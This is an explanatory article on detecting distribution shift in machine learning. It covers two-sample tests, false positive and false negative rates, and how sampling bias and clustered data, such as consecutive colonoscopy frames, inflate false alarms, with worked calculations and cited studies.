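# Sampling bias, false alarms and error reporting in distribution shift detection

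## Distribution shift, shift detectors and their two kinds of error

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distributions of the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Models often become less accurate under such a shift, but their predictions keep the same form, so the loss can go unnoticed. A shift detector is a program that compares incoming data with a reference sample, usually training or validation data, and raises an alarm when the two appear to differ. It can make two kinds of error: false alarms, when nothing has shifted, and missed shifts. How often each occurs depends on how sensitive the user makes the detector and on how the incoming data are collected. Many detectors treat incoming data as a random sample even when they are not, as with images that all come from one camera or one night.

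Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, define a shift as an inequality between joint distributions. With $x$ for an input, such as an image, and $y$ for its correct label, a shift has occurred if

$$P_{\text{train}}(x,y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x,y),$$

where "test" stands for the data met in use. Since $P(x,y) = P(y \mid x)\,P(x)$, the change can sit in different places. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a documentation page for a data-checking software library, has the example of a vehicle detection system whose training images mostly show clear daylight and which then has to work in heavy fog. The images have changed and the relation between image and label has not (covariate shift). In label shift the classes change in frequency, as when targets made up half the training images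 and are rare in the field. In concept drift the inputs stay as they were and the right answer changes, for instance because a new type of vehicle looks like an old one but belongs in another class. A detector that sees only inputs has no way of noticing pure concept drift, and correct labels often arrive late or never.

Distribution shift can make a medical network much less accurate. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues trained a network to outline polyps, growths on the bowel wall, in colonoscopy images. They counted an image as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the area they cover together, exceeded 0.5. The network's accuracy was 0.87 on held-out images from the familiar sources. On three outside datasets it was 0.74, 0.71 and, for Etis-Larib, 0.33. The datasets come from different centres with different equipment. A clinic that relied on the 0.87 figure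 would expect the network to fail on about one image in eight, but on data like Etis-Larib it would fail on about two in three.

Other shifts do less damage. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) moved classifiers of aerial photographs from one image collection to two others and saw accuracy fall by roughly 5 to 14 percentage points. Some shifts do no damage. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) split a set of object photographs by camera angle, training a classifier on one half of the circle and applying it to the other. Their test detected a shift, but the classifier worked as well as before. An alarm in such a case may waste time, but it is not a false alarm, because the distributions did differ.

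### Single inputs and whole batches

Some detectors score each input separately, with a higher score meaning that the input is more likely to be shifted. The score can be based, for example, on how uncertain the model's prediction is or on how far the input lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Other detectors take a group of incoming inputs, called a batch (or a window in many papers), and test whether the group as a whole could have come from the training distribution.

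A single-input detector gives a result immediately and can identify individual unusual images, but it can miss a shift that contains none. For example, if targets become rare in the field, each image could still have appeared in training, and only the proportions have changed. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues call an input out-of-distribution when it has almost no probability under the training distribution, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \approx 0$, and a population can shift without containing any such inputs. Detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty also fail to flag inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence, according to DataEval.

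Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv found in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* that this weakness depends a good deal on the model. They scored images one at a time by the model's confidence or its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and tested whether the average score in a window differed from that in the reference sample. With one network, ResNet50, and windows of 1,000 images, these methods reached AUROCs (a summary over all alarm thresholds, with 100 as perfect separation) of 88 and 90, while the better batch methods reached 100. With the two other networks in the study, their AUROCs were between 97 and 99, about the same as those of the batch methods.

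Batch tests, by contrast, can miss a few strange inputs among many ordinary ones. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the best test detected 64% of shifts from 100 images when the shift affected every image, and 25% when it affected one image in ten. They suggest that outlier detection, which looks for single strange inputs, may work better when only some inputs are shifted. A batch test also has to wait until the batch is full, which matters on a drone but hardly at all in a monthly audit.

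### The two-sample pipeline

The procedure in *Failing Loudly* is still the standard way to test a batch for distribution shift, and later methods mostly change one part of it. The user has a reference sample from the training distribution $p$ and a batch from an unknown distribution $q$. The null hypothesis is that $p(x) = q(x)$, and the detector raises an alarm if the data make this hypothesis implausible enough.

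The procedure starts by reducing each input to a few features. Even a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixel values, and two-sample tests, which ask whether two samples come from the same distribution, lose power on data with so many dimensions. Rabanser and colleagues compared several reductions, including principal components, random projections and autoencoders (networks that learn to compress an image and rebuild it). The class probabilities of the classifier already in use, ten numbers per image for ten classes, worked best overall and were also the easiest to obtain. Any such reduction loses information. Many different images share the same ten numbers, so a shift can in principle disappear at this step, and the test then can't detect it.

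Next comes a comparison of batch and reference sample, one feature at a time, with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For any value $z$, let $F_p(z)$ be the share of the reference sample whose feature is at or below $z$, and $F_q(z)$ the same share for the batch. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, wherever it occurs:

$$Z = \sup_z \left| F_p(z) - F_q(z) \right|.$$

Suppose the feature is the probability that the classifier gives to "cat". If 40% of the reference images and 50% of the images in the batch have a value of 0.1 or less, the gap at that value is 0.10. If the gap is no wider at any other value, then $Z = 0.10$.

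The test turns this statistic into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as wide if both samples were random draws from the same distribution. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a significance level $\alpha$ that the user chose beforehand, commonly 5%. Testing several features produces several p-values, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features. With ten features and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector raises an alarm only if at least one p-value falls below 0.005.

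The p-value depends on batch size as well as on the size of the gap. With a reference sample of 1,000 and a single feature, the usual large-sample approximation gives a 5% significance threshold of about 0.14 for a batch of 100 and about 0.06 for a batch of 1,000. The gap of 0.10 from the example would therefore trigger an alarm only in the larger batch. This is why DataEval warns that very large batches make differences of no practical importance statistically significant, while small batches leave real shifts undetected.

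Maximum mean discrepancy is a common alternative to testing each feature separately. It uses a kernel (a function that measures how similar two inputs are) to map both samples into a new space, then takes the squared distance between their averages there. Because it compares all the features jointly, it can detect changes that separate tests miss. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of test to the features and label of artificial data streams in which the relation between features and label changed but the distribution of the features did not. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the separate columns missed every change in two of the five families of streams, while the kernel-based tests caught the changes in all five.

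These detectors are not very sensitive when data are scarce. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts on two datasets of small images. On average, the version with classifier outputs and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected 19% of the shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. Pullu and colleagues repeated the experiments for three variants without the classifier. Their detection rates differed from the published ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, and by as much as 14 in single cases. The broad pattern therefore seems reliable.

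### Thresholds and error rates

Every detector described so far computes a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. If a detector produces a p-value, where small values indicate a shift, one minus the p-value can serve as the score, with $1 - \alpha$ as the threshold. Measuring how often a detector errs at a given threshold requires cases where it is known whether a shift occurred. The counts below come from an invented example in which a team has run a detector on 100 shifted and 200 unshifted batches.

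| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted batches | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Unshifted batches | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unshifted batches that raise an alarm, here 10 out of 200, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of shifted batches that raise no alarm, here 30 out of 100, or 30%. The true positive rate (TPR) is one minus the FNR, or 70%, and the true negative rate (TNR) is one minus the FPR, or 95%. "Positive" here means that the detector reports a shift, though some papers, including one by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, treat the familiar data as the positive class. For a single-input detector, "inputs" replaces "batches" in these definitions.

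Each rate has its own row of the table as denominator, so neither changes if the team adds more batches of the other kind. Plain accuracy does change. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 200 of these 300 batches, and on a still larger share if shifted batches were scarcer. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the two rates of correct answers:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{FPR} + \text{FNR}).$$

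Balanced accuracy is 0.825 in the example, and 0.5 for a detector that always raises the alarm or never does. It doesn't show how the errors are split between false alarms and missed shifts. An FPR of 30% with an FNR of 5% also gives 0.825, but the two detectors would be very different to use. The best detector that Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tried on the polyp images had a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Such a detector could raise no false alarms and miss half of all shifts, or it could have an FPR and an FNR of 25% each.

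Raising the threshold can turn false alarms into correct silences, but it can also turn correct alarms into missed shifts, so the FPR never rises and the FNR never falls. AUROC and AUPR summarise performance over all possible thresholds, but a detector in use must run at one. Almansour and Tonguz's results for single-input detectors show how severe the trade-off can be. They tested six methods on one pair of aerial image collections, with each method's threshold set to catch 95% of the shifted images. At these thresholds, the methods also raised alarms on between 83% and 88% of the familiar images.

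For batch tests, Almansour and Tonguz used a different measure, the TPR, which is the share of shifted windows in which the test found a significant change. The batch tests scored well on it once the windows were large enough. However, a detector that raised the alarm on every window would have a TPR of 100%, so a high TPR means little without the FPR.

### What a 5% significance level guarantees

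The significance level of a batch test is by definition the largest probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true. If the user chooses a level of 5%, at most one unshifted batch in twenty should raise an alarm, so measuring the FPR may seem unnecessary.

The guarantee holds only if the test's assumptions hold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is calculated on the assumption that every value in both samples is an independent random draw. Maximum mean discrepancy usually gets its p-value from a permutation test, which pools the two samples, repeatedly splits the pool at random into two groups, and checks how often these groups differ at least as much as the original samples did. The permutation test needs a slightly weaker condition, which is that the pooled inputs are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Random samples from one distribution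 satisfy both conditions. If the incoming batch is selected from the same distribution in some other way, the p-value is no longer the probability it is defined to be, and the true FPR can be far from 5%.

When batches are drawn at random, the tests raise no more false alarms on average than their significance level allows. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of census records, drawing each day's batch at random from the reference data. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests at the 5% level raised an alarm on fewer than one of the 30 days on average, while a 5% false alarm rate would give 1.5. This is a small preprint with one dataset, but its result matches theory.

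Pullu and colleagues tested for drift in a table of 137.5 million rows from the shopping platform Trendyol. To save computing time, their Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests compared the first 20,000 rows of each window with the first 10,000 rows of the reference table, instead of drawing rows at random. The tests had a nominal 5% level but raised an alarm on every window, including all those without injected drift, which made the alarms useless. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to columns that resemble identification numbers, combined with this way of picking rows. They caution that the 100% alarm rate is not a false positive rate in the classical sense, since shopping data may vary naturally from window to window. The case therefore cannot show how much of the excess over 5% came from sampling alone.

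In *A Robust Framework for Distributional Shift Detection Under Sample-Bias*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2024) tie false positives more directly to biased sampling and report that choosing different reference data often eliminated them. *Failing Loudly* had left this problem open. Its main experiments used random splits of the data, and Rabanser and colleagues' list of future work included detecting shift in streaming data, where neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated.

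## How a biased sample differs from a shifted distribution

Sampling bias arises when some members of a population have a better chance than others of entering a sample. Let $S$ be a selection variable that equals 1 if an input enters the batch and 0 if it does not. If $P(x)$ is the distribution of inputs in the population behind the training data, Bayes' rule gives the distribution inside the batch:

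$$P(x \mid S=1) = \frac{P(S=1 \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(S=1)}.$$

The batch follows the training distribution multiplied by a weight, $w(x) = P(S=1 \mid x)/P(S=1)$, which is an input's chance of selection divided by the average chance. The batch follows the training distribution itself only if every input has the same chance of selection, so that the weight is 1 everywhere.

Suppose one in ten of a hospital's patients is over 75. One ward admits 45% of the patients over 75 and 5% of the rest, so the average chance of admission is $0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.09$. The weight for older patients is $0.45/0.09 = 5$, and they make up half the ward instead of a tenth. With a large enough batch from this ward, a two-sample test will correctly reject the hypothesis that the batch and the training data have the same distribution, even though the hospital's patients, diseases and scanners haven't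 changed.

### What selection can do to a distribution

Selection can change the proportions of inputs in the training population, but it cannot add new ones. If $P(x)$ is zero, the probability of $x$ is still zero after selection. For example, if the training population contains only images taken in clear daylight, a foggy image cannot be the result of sampling bias.

Within that limit, selection can produce the same distribution as almost any change. Suppose a new distribution $Q(x)$ is nowhere more than $M$ times as large as $P(x)$. Selecting each input with probability $Q(x)/(M\,P(x))$ then yields exactly $Q$. If the whole district aged until half of the hospital's patients were over 75, the new patients could have the same distribution of inputs as the old ward. Wong (2022), in lecture notes titled *Distribution shift*, calls such a change subpopulation shift, in which the range of possible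 inputs stays the same but the groups change in size, for example from 50% dogs and 50% cats to 90% dogs and 10% cats. No test based on the photographs alone can distinguish dogs becoming more common from the photographer going to a dog show. Distinguishing them requires more batches or knowledge of how the batch was collected.

Selection may also change the relation between input and label. Cieslak and Chawla (2007), in *Detecting Fractures in Classifier Performance*, distinguish three cases using terms from the statistics of missing data. If selection depends on neither the input nor the label (missing completely at random), the sample is smaller but still representative. If it depends only on the input, so that $P(S=1 \mid x,y) = P(S=1 \mid x)$, the mix of inputs changes but $P(y \mid x)$ does not (missing at random). If it still depends on the label once the input is known, $P(y \mid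 x)$ can change too (missing not at random). Suppose doctors refer patients to a clinic partly because of pain, which no image shows. Patients with the same image will then have the disease more often inside the clinic than outside, and a detector that checks only images will miss this difference, just as it misses concept drift.

### Four things an alarm can mean

Whether an alarm is false depends on what the user counts as a shift. A user may want an alarm for any difference in distribution, for inputs that the training data do not cover, for a change that known conditions cannot explain, or for a loss of accuracy.

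Most of the literature on two-sample tests, including the paper by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, uses the broadest meaning. Under that meaning, the alarm on the older patients' ward is correct, and false alarms arise only by chance. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) defines the false alarm rate as the worst-case probability of detection when the data are independent draws from one distribution. A biased batch does not meet that condition, so an alarm on it does not count toward the rate. Some work on AI safety goes further. *Distributional Shifts*, a page on the forum LessWrong, describes a usage in which violations of the assumption of independent, identically distributed data count as distributional shifts.

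A user who worries about unfamiliar inputs wants an alarm only when $P_{\text{train}}(x) \approx 0$ for some incoming inputs. The survey *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) uses a stricter definition, reserving "out-of-distribution" for outliers that share no semantic content with the training data. On either definition, an alarm caused by selection alone is false, because selection cannot produce such inputs. The drawback is that older patients can go from a tenth of the data to half without any warning.

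Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, propose a narrower question than whether the distributions differ. The user names a context $C$ that may vary, such as the time of day, and the detector looks for differences that remain when it compares like with like. The null hypothesis becomes

$$P_{\text{train}}(x \mid C=c) = P_{\text{batch}}(x \mid C=c)$$

for every context $c$ that occurs in the batch. Contexts that occur only in the training data don't matter. Cobb and Van Looveren argue that varying contexts are normal in practice: different age groups use an application at different times of the week, and food orders depend on the weather. An alarm is false in this sense if the listed conditions account for the whole difference.

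Finally, a user may care only whether the model has become less accurate. Let $\ell$ be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. If selection depends on the label only through the input, the expected error rate in the batch is the training average of $w(x)\,\ell$. Since the weights average 1,

$$\text{error}_{\text{batch}} - \text{error}_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}[w(x)\,\ell] - \mathbb{E}[\ell] = \operatorname{Cov}(w(x), \ell).$$

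The error rate rises if selection favours inputs the model tends to get wrong, and falls if it favours easy ones. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) use the same kind of reweighting, with a further factor for missing labels, to estimate a model's error in a new population before deployment. Suppose the hospital's model is wrong about 28% of patients over 75 and 8% of the others. Its error rate is 10% across the hospital and 18% on the ward, so an alarm about the ward is correct. If the model were wrong about 10% of each group, its error rate would be 10% in both places, and the same alarm on the same patients would be false.

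Tests designed to detect harmful shifts can still raise alarms when nothing has shifted. One such test is Detectron, from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022). *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), which proposes a rival method, reports that Detectron raised 1,126 alarms out of a possible 1,700 on samples of 100 with no shift.

### Four hard cases

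The table shows how an alarm would count in four situations. In each, the population has not changed since training.

| Batch | Any difference | Unfamiliar inputs | Unexplained change | Lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive frames from one colonoscopy | Correct about this patient | False, unless the patient is very unusual | False if the video is no odder than those of other single patients | Depends on this patient |
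| One night from a camera whose model learned from day and night images | Correct | False | False if time of day is a listed condition | Correct if the model is worse at night |
| A batch with one class missing | Correct | False | False if class frequencies may vary | Correct if the missing class was an easy one |
| A ward of older patients | Correct | False, unless the training data contain very few of them | False if age is a listed condition | Correct if the model is worse on older patients |

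Successive frames of a colonoscopy are nearly identical. *Polyp Matching Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports the time from first to last sight of a polyp as the camera passes. About half of the passages took up to 7 seconds, and a tenth took more than three minutes. At 25 frames a second, 7 seconds is 175 frames, so a batch of 100 consecutive frames may contain a single polyp or none. Still images have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *WCE Polyp Detection with Triplet based Embeddings* (2019), a study of pictures from swallowed capsule cameras, the 2,136 images with polyps show only 165 different polyps, from 52 of the 120 procedures. A random sample of 100 of these images would include many patients, whereas 100 consecutive video frames come from one patient.

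Even "any difference in distribution" is ambiguous when all the frames come from one patient. That patient's frames have a different distribution from frames of all patients, so an alarm is correct about that patient. But if the clinic picked the patient at random, each frame, taken by itself, had the same distribution before the draw as a frame from the training population, although the frames are not independent. The alarm is therefore false as a statement about the process that supplies the clinic with images.

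Listing the patient's identity as a context would not help, because Cobb and Van Looveren require contexts in the batch to occur in the reference data too, and a new patient has no images there. It is more useful to compare the video with those of other single patients, to see whether it differs from the training data more than one patient's video usually does. Accuracy should be judged with a similar allowance, because a model can fail on one odd polyp for 175 frames without having become worse on patients in general. In their 2025 experiments, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues counted the model as correct on a batch unless its accuracy fell below the first percentile of accuracies on familiar batches.

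The night camera example comes from Cobb and Van Looveren, who point out that the model's owner does not want alarms all night because it is dark. A daytime batch also differs from the mixed training data, so with large batches a test for any difference would raise alarms day and night. Listing the time of day as context stops both kinds of alarm. In their illustration, a night batch may contain only wolves and owls without raising an alarm, but an owl in a daytime batch is still a change worth reporting. A night with nine owls to every wolf is also worth reporting if the two are usually equally common, although a user who cares only about unfamiliar inputs would call that alarm false. If the model is less accurate in the dark, a nightly alarm correctly warns of lost accuracy, but the owner could have learned this once from the validation images.

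Researchers have treated a missing class in opposite ways. Mejia and Gornet, in *Detecting shifts in your data*, removed varying shares of the zeros from a test set of handwritten digits and wanted their detector to flag the change. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, included a shift that keeps only one class. But Cobb and Van Looveren built batches in which the model predicted only some of six groups of objects, and described the difference as one "we wish to allow". Both choices can be reasonable. If zeros disappear from the amounts on a bank's cheques, something is probably broken, but it is normal for an hour of wildlife photographs to include no foxes.

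Ignoring changes in how often each class is predicted is risky, because a class can also disappear from the predictions when the model stops recognising it. A method that compares images only with reference images of the same predicted class can still detect this. If the model starts to classify zeros as sixes, the images it predicts to be sixes will look unlike the sixes in the reference data. A batch without one class can even be easier to classify than usual. If ten classes are equally common and a model is right on 95% of the images in nine of them and 50% in the tenth, its accuracy is 90.5%, which rises to 95% when the tenth class is absent. An alarm would then correctly signal a change in the distribution, even though accuracy had improved.

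On the ward of older patients, a detector with age as a listed condition compares older patients with older patients and raises no alarm, even though the model's error rate there is almost twice the hospital's average. This can harm patients. It is also unclear how rare older patients must be in the training data before they count as unfamiliar. If they make up a tenth of 10,000 training patients, there are 1,000 of them, which most people would call adequate coverage. At one in a thousand there are only ten, and the definition $P_{\text{train}}(x) \approx 0$ sets no cut-off between the two.

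### Whether a detector should flag sampling bias

Several works treat selection bias as a form or cause of shift. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, list bias from the design of experiments as a cause of dataset shift, and slides from a University of Pennsylvania course (2019) list sample selection bias as a common cause. Wong classifies sampling bias as a type of covariate shift. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt say that sampling bias is very frequent in practice and neglected in benchmarks. They simulated it in several ways, including one in which records farther from the average record were less likely to be kept, and they counted an alarm on such data as a success.

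1. The accuracy that a team measures before deployment is an average over the training distribution.
2. Selection changes the weights in that average.
3. Models are often worse on some groups than on others, so the new weights can mean lower accuracy.
4. A detector should warn its users when the measured accuracy may no longer apply.

Cieslak and Chawla offer some evidence for the third premise. They trained four kinds of classifier on nine datasets, then removed from the test data the records with the highest 25% or 50% of values on one feature. Accuracy on the test data differed more clearly from accuracy on the validation data as the bias grew stronger. In the most severe condition, it differed on every dataset at a confidence level of 85%. However, the p-values do not measure how large the differences were, and Cieslak and Chawla also hid the feature from the classifiers in the most severe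 condition, so some of the difference there may have come from the missing information.

By contrast, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues (2024) regard sample bias as unavoidable in most practical machine learning systems and count alarms on biased but familiar data as false positives. Statisticians who compare two populations have a similar concern. In *Effect Inference From Two-Group Data With Sampling Bias*, Zachariah and Stoica (2019) note that standard estimates of the difference between two population means become unreliable when the samples are biased. They count a reported difference as a false positive if the populations themselves do not differ.

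1. Almost every batch in use is biased in some way, because data arrive by patient, by camera or by hour.
2. A sensitive detector that flags bias will therefore raise an alarm on almost every batch.
3. The model has already learned from inputs like these, only in other proportions, so the user has no reason to retrain it or switch it off.
4. Alarms that call for no response make users ignore the ones that do.

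The third premise is the weak one, since a model can still do badly on a group that was present but rare in its training data. Ulichney and Coston cite several studies in which medical imaging models under-diagnosed under-represented groups. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues themselves say in their 2025 paper that poorly represented data, such as the moments before a road accident, carry the highest risk for systems like self-driving cars.

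Defenders of the nuisance view can reasonably reply that such a failure is not particular to the batch. The hospital's model is wrong about 28% of older patients wherever they are, and a representative batch from the whole hospital would raise no alarm about them. Breaking accuracy down by age before deployment would find the problem sooner. But this works only for groups that somebody thought to check and that have labelled data. As Ulichney and Coston note, hospitals often learn outcomes only for the patients whom doctors chose to test, so poor performance on the others may not appear in the labelled data. An alarm may then be the first sign of the problem, particularly if the detector also identifies the over-represented inputs, as Rabanser and colleagues wanted detectors to do.

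The two sides disagree partly because they have different samples in mind. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt define selection bias as a fault of the training data, and give the example of web surveys that under-represent people with limited internet access. That mismatch lasts as long as the model is in use. It can also expose the model to wholly unfamiliar inputs, because its users may include people the survey could not have reached. The biased batches that worry Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues come from incoming data, and the next batch may be biased in a different direction. A two-sample test treats its two samples alike, so an alarm doesn't show which one is biased.

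Cobb and Van Looveren describe making the detector less sensitive as a common response to unwanted alarms, but object that it also makes the detector miss changes that could do harm. Listing the conditions that may vary is more precise, but requires the user to know which variations are harmless. For the hospital ward, listing age is safe only if someone has checked how well the model does on older patients.

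## How biased sampling raises the false positive rate

A biased batch can cause false alarms when it contains familiar inputs in unusual proportions, when its inputs are too similar to one another, or when it comes from a group of inputs on which the detector errs more often than usual. The calculations below count an alarm as false if the population that the training data came from has not changed. A user who wants an alarm for any difference in distribution would consider some of these alarms correct.

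### Familiar inputs in unusual proportions

Suppose a shift detector for a wildlife camera has a large reference sample, half day images and half night images. The detector runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a single feature, brightness, and every night image is darker than every day image. Half of the reference sample lies below any brightness $z$ between the two groups, so $F_p(z) = 0.5$. If a batch of 32 images comes from a source that supplies 90% night images, then $F_q(z) = 0.9$ on average, and the expected gap is 0.4.

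Whether such a gap triggers an alarm depends on how wide gaps become by chance. If the reference sample is much larger than the batch, the largest gap in a random batch of $n$ images exceeds $d$ with a probability of about $2e^{-2nd^2}$. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives the threshold

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}} \approx \frac{1.36}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 0.24 for 32 images. A batch with 24 night images already exceeds it, because $24/32 - 0.5 = 0.25$. The number of night images follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of 24 or more is 99.7%. A test with a nominal level of 5% therefore has an FPR above 99% on these batches. If half of all batches are 90% night and the other half 90% day, the images of a whole month match the reference sample, and nearly every batch still raises an alarm.

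The same reasoning covers any two groups. Let $\pi$ be the share of night images in the reference sample and $\pi'$ their share in the source of the batch. Then

$$F_q(z) - F_p(z) = (\pi' - \pi)\,\bigl(F_{\text{night}}(z) - F_{\text{day}}(z)\bigr),$$

so the largest gap is the change in proportion multiplied by the largest gap between the two groups. In the example this is $0.4 \times 1$. With a feature that separates day from night only half as well, the gap is 0.2, which is below the threshold for a batch of 32 but above it for batches of 47 or more. A milder imbalance also needs a larger batch. If 60% of the images come from the night and brightness separates the groups fully, the gap of 0.1 equals the threshold at about 185 images, and roughly half of such batches will raise an alarm.

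The results of an experiment by Rabanser and colleagues agree well with this formula. They removed 10%, 50% or all of the images of one class from test sets with ten classes. Removing the whole class changes its share by 10 percentage points, removing half by about 5, and removing a tenth by about 1. With ten classifier outputs, a Bonferroni correction and 10,000 reference images, the formula gives a necessary batch size of about 300 images for the complete removal and 1,500 for the removal of half, while the smallest change should escape detection even with 10,000. A test should therefore detect about a third of the cases with 500 or 1,000 images and two thirds with 10,000. The measured rates were 33% with 500 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. The calculation assumes that the classifier separates the missing class almost perfectly from the others, so the close agreement may be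 partly luck.

A test can detect an extreme class imbalance from very few images. When Rabanser and colleagues moderately rotated, moved and enlarged images, their test detected the change from 20 images in 37% of cases. When the batch also contained only one of the ten classes, the test detected a change every time.

The Bonferroni correction does little to prevent these false positives. With ten features, it raises the threshold for a batch of 32 from 0.24 to 0.31, but about 96% of batches from the night-heavy source still exceed the higher threshold on brightness alone.

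### Inputs that resemble one another

A batch can also distort a test's result when nobody can say which group it over-represents. For example, if a feature is high in one frame from a colonoscopy, it is likely to be high in the others. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intracluster correlation $\rho$. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) defines $\rho$ as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. Here each patient is a cluster, and $\rho$ ranges from 0, if patients do not differ on average, to 1, if all frames from a patient have the same value.

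Let a feature have variance $\sigma^2$ in the population, and let a batch contain $n$ inputs from one cluster. The variance of their sum consists of $n$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the batch mean:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For independent inputs, the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$. Collecting the sample in clusters multiplies this variance by the factor in square brackets, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish named the design effect in 1965.

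Consider a simple detector that knows the training mean $\mu$ and raises an alarm if the batch mean differs from it by more than $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. On independent inputs it has an FPR of 5%. If the batch mean is roughly normally distributed from patient to patient, its real FPR is

$$\text{FPR} = 2\left[1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)\rho}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 32 inputs with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 31 \times 0.1 = 4.1$. The batch mean varies $\sqrt{4.1} \approx 2.02$ times as much as the detector's formula allows, so the alarm threshold lies only $1.96/2.02 = 0.97$ true standard deviations from the mean. A third of a normal distribution lies farther out than that. The table gives the real FPR for other cases.

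| Correlation $\rho$ | 8 inputs | 32 inputs | 64 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 9% | 12% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 33% | 47% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 63% | 73% | 93% |

Larger batches raise the false positive rate further because the threshold keeps shrinking while the standard deviation of the batch mean levels off. The threshold falls from $0.69\sigma$ with 8 inputs to $0.25\sigma$ with 64 and $0.06\sigma$ with 1,000. At a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation falls from $0.46\sigma$ with 8 inputs to $0.34\sigma$ with 64, but it can never fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, which is $0.32\sigma$ here. More frames of one patient average out the differences between frames but not the difference between that patient and others.

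The effective sample size, the actual size divided by the design effect, expresses the same limit. A batch of 1,000 inputs with a correlation of 0.1 carries as much information about the population mean as 9.9 independent inputs. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, a survey of medical practices, notes that the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters when members of each cluster are very similar. Frames from one colonoscopy form a single cluster, so their effective sample size approaches one when they are very similar.

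Trials that assign whole clinics or classes to a treatment face the same problem, and the literature on their methods gives some idea of realistic correlations. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intracluster correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, although the range is very wide. Those figures describe groups of different people, and frames from one video are presumably much more alike. Even a correlation of 0.01 matters in large clusters. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that it multiplies the standard error by 1.04 with 10 people per cluster, 1.41 with 100 and 3.31 with 1,000.

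Small batches with weak correlation raise the FPR only slightly. *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* simulated trials in which only one arm is clustered, which is similar to comparing a clustered batch with a random reference sample. At a correlation of 0.01, a test that ignored the clustering had an average FPR of 6.1%, or 5.6% when clusters had at most ten members.

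The design effect also applies to batches with unusual proportions, because these can be treated as correlated samples. In the wildlife example, half of the batches were 90% night and half were 90% day. For an observer who does not know which type will come next, images within a batch are correlated, with $\rho = 0.64$ for whether an image shows night. The normal approximation then gives an FPR of 67% for a test of the share of night images, but the actual FPR is over 99% because every batch differs from the reference sample by the same large amount. The formula therefore gives a rough estimate of the problem's size, which can be far off when clusters fall into a few distinct types.

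### When the correlation fades

In many data streams, inputs resemble their neighbours but not inputs from much later. Suppose neighbouring inputs have a correlation of $\varphi$, inputs two steps apart $\varphi^2$, and so on. As the batch grows, its design effect levels off at $(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$, and the FPR levels off above 5% instead of rising towards 100%.

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured how this kind of dependence affects maximum mean discrepancy with a permutation test. They compared samples of 500 points from the same two-dimensional normal distribution. Some samples consisted of independent draws, and others came from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that generates each point from the previous one, so that neighbouring points are similar even though the points follow the right distribution in the long run.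 At a nominal level of 5%, the false positive rate was 4% when both samples consisted of independent draws, 53% when one came from the Gibbs sampler, and 68% when both did.

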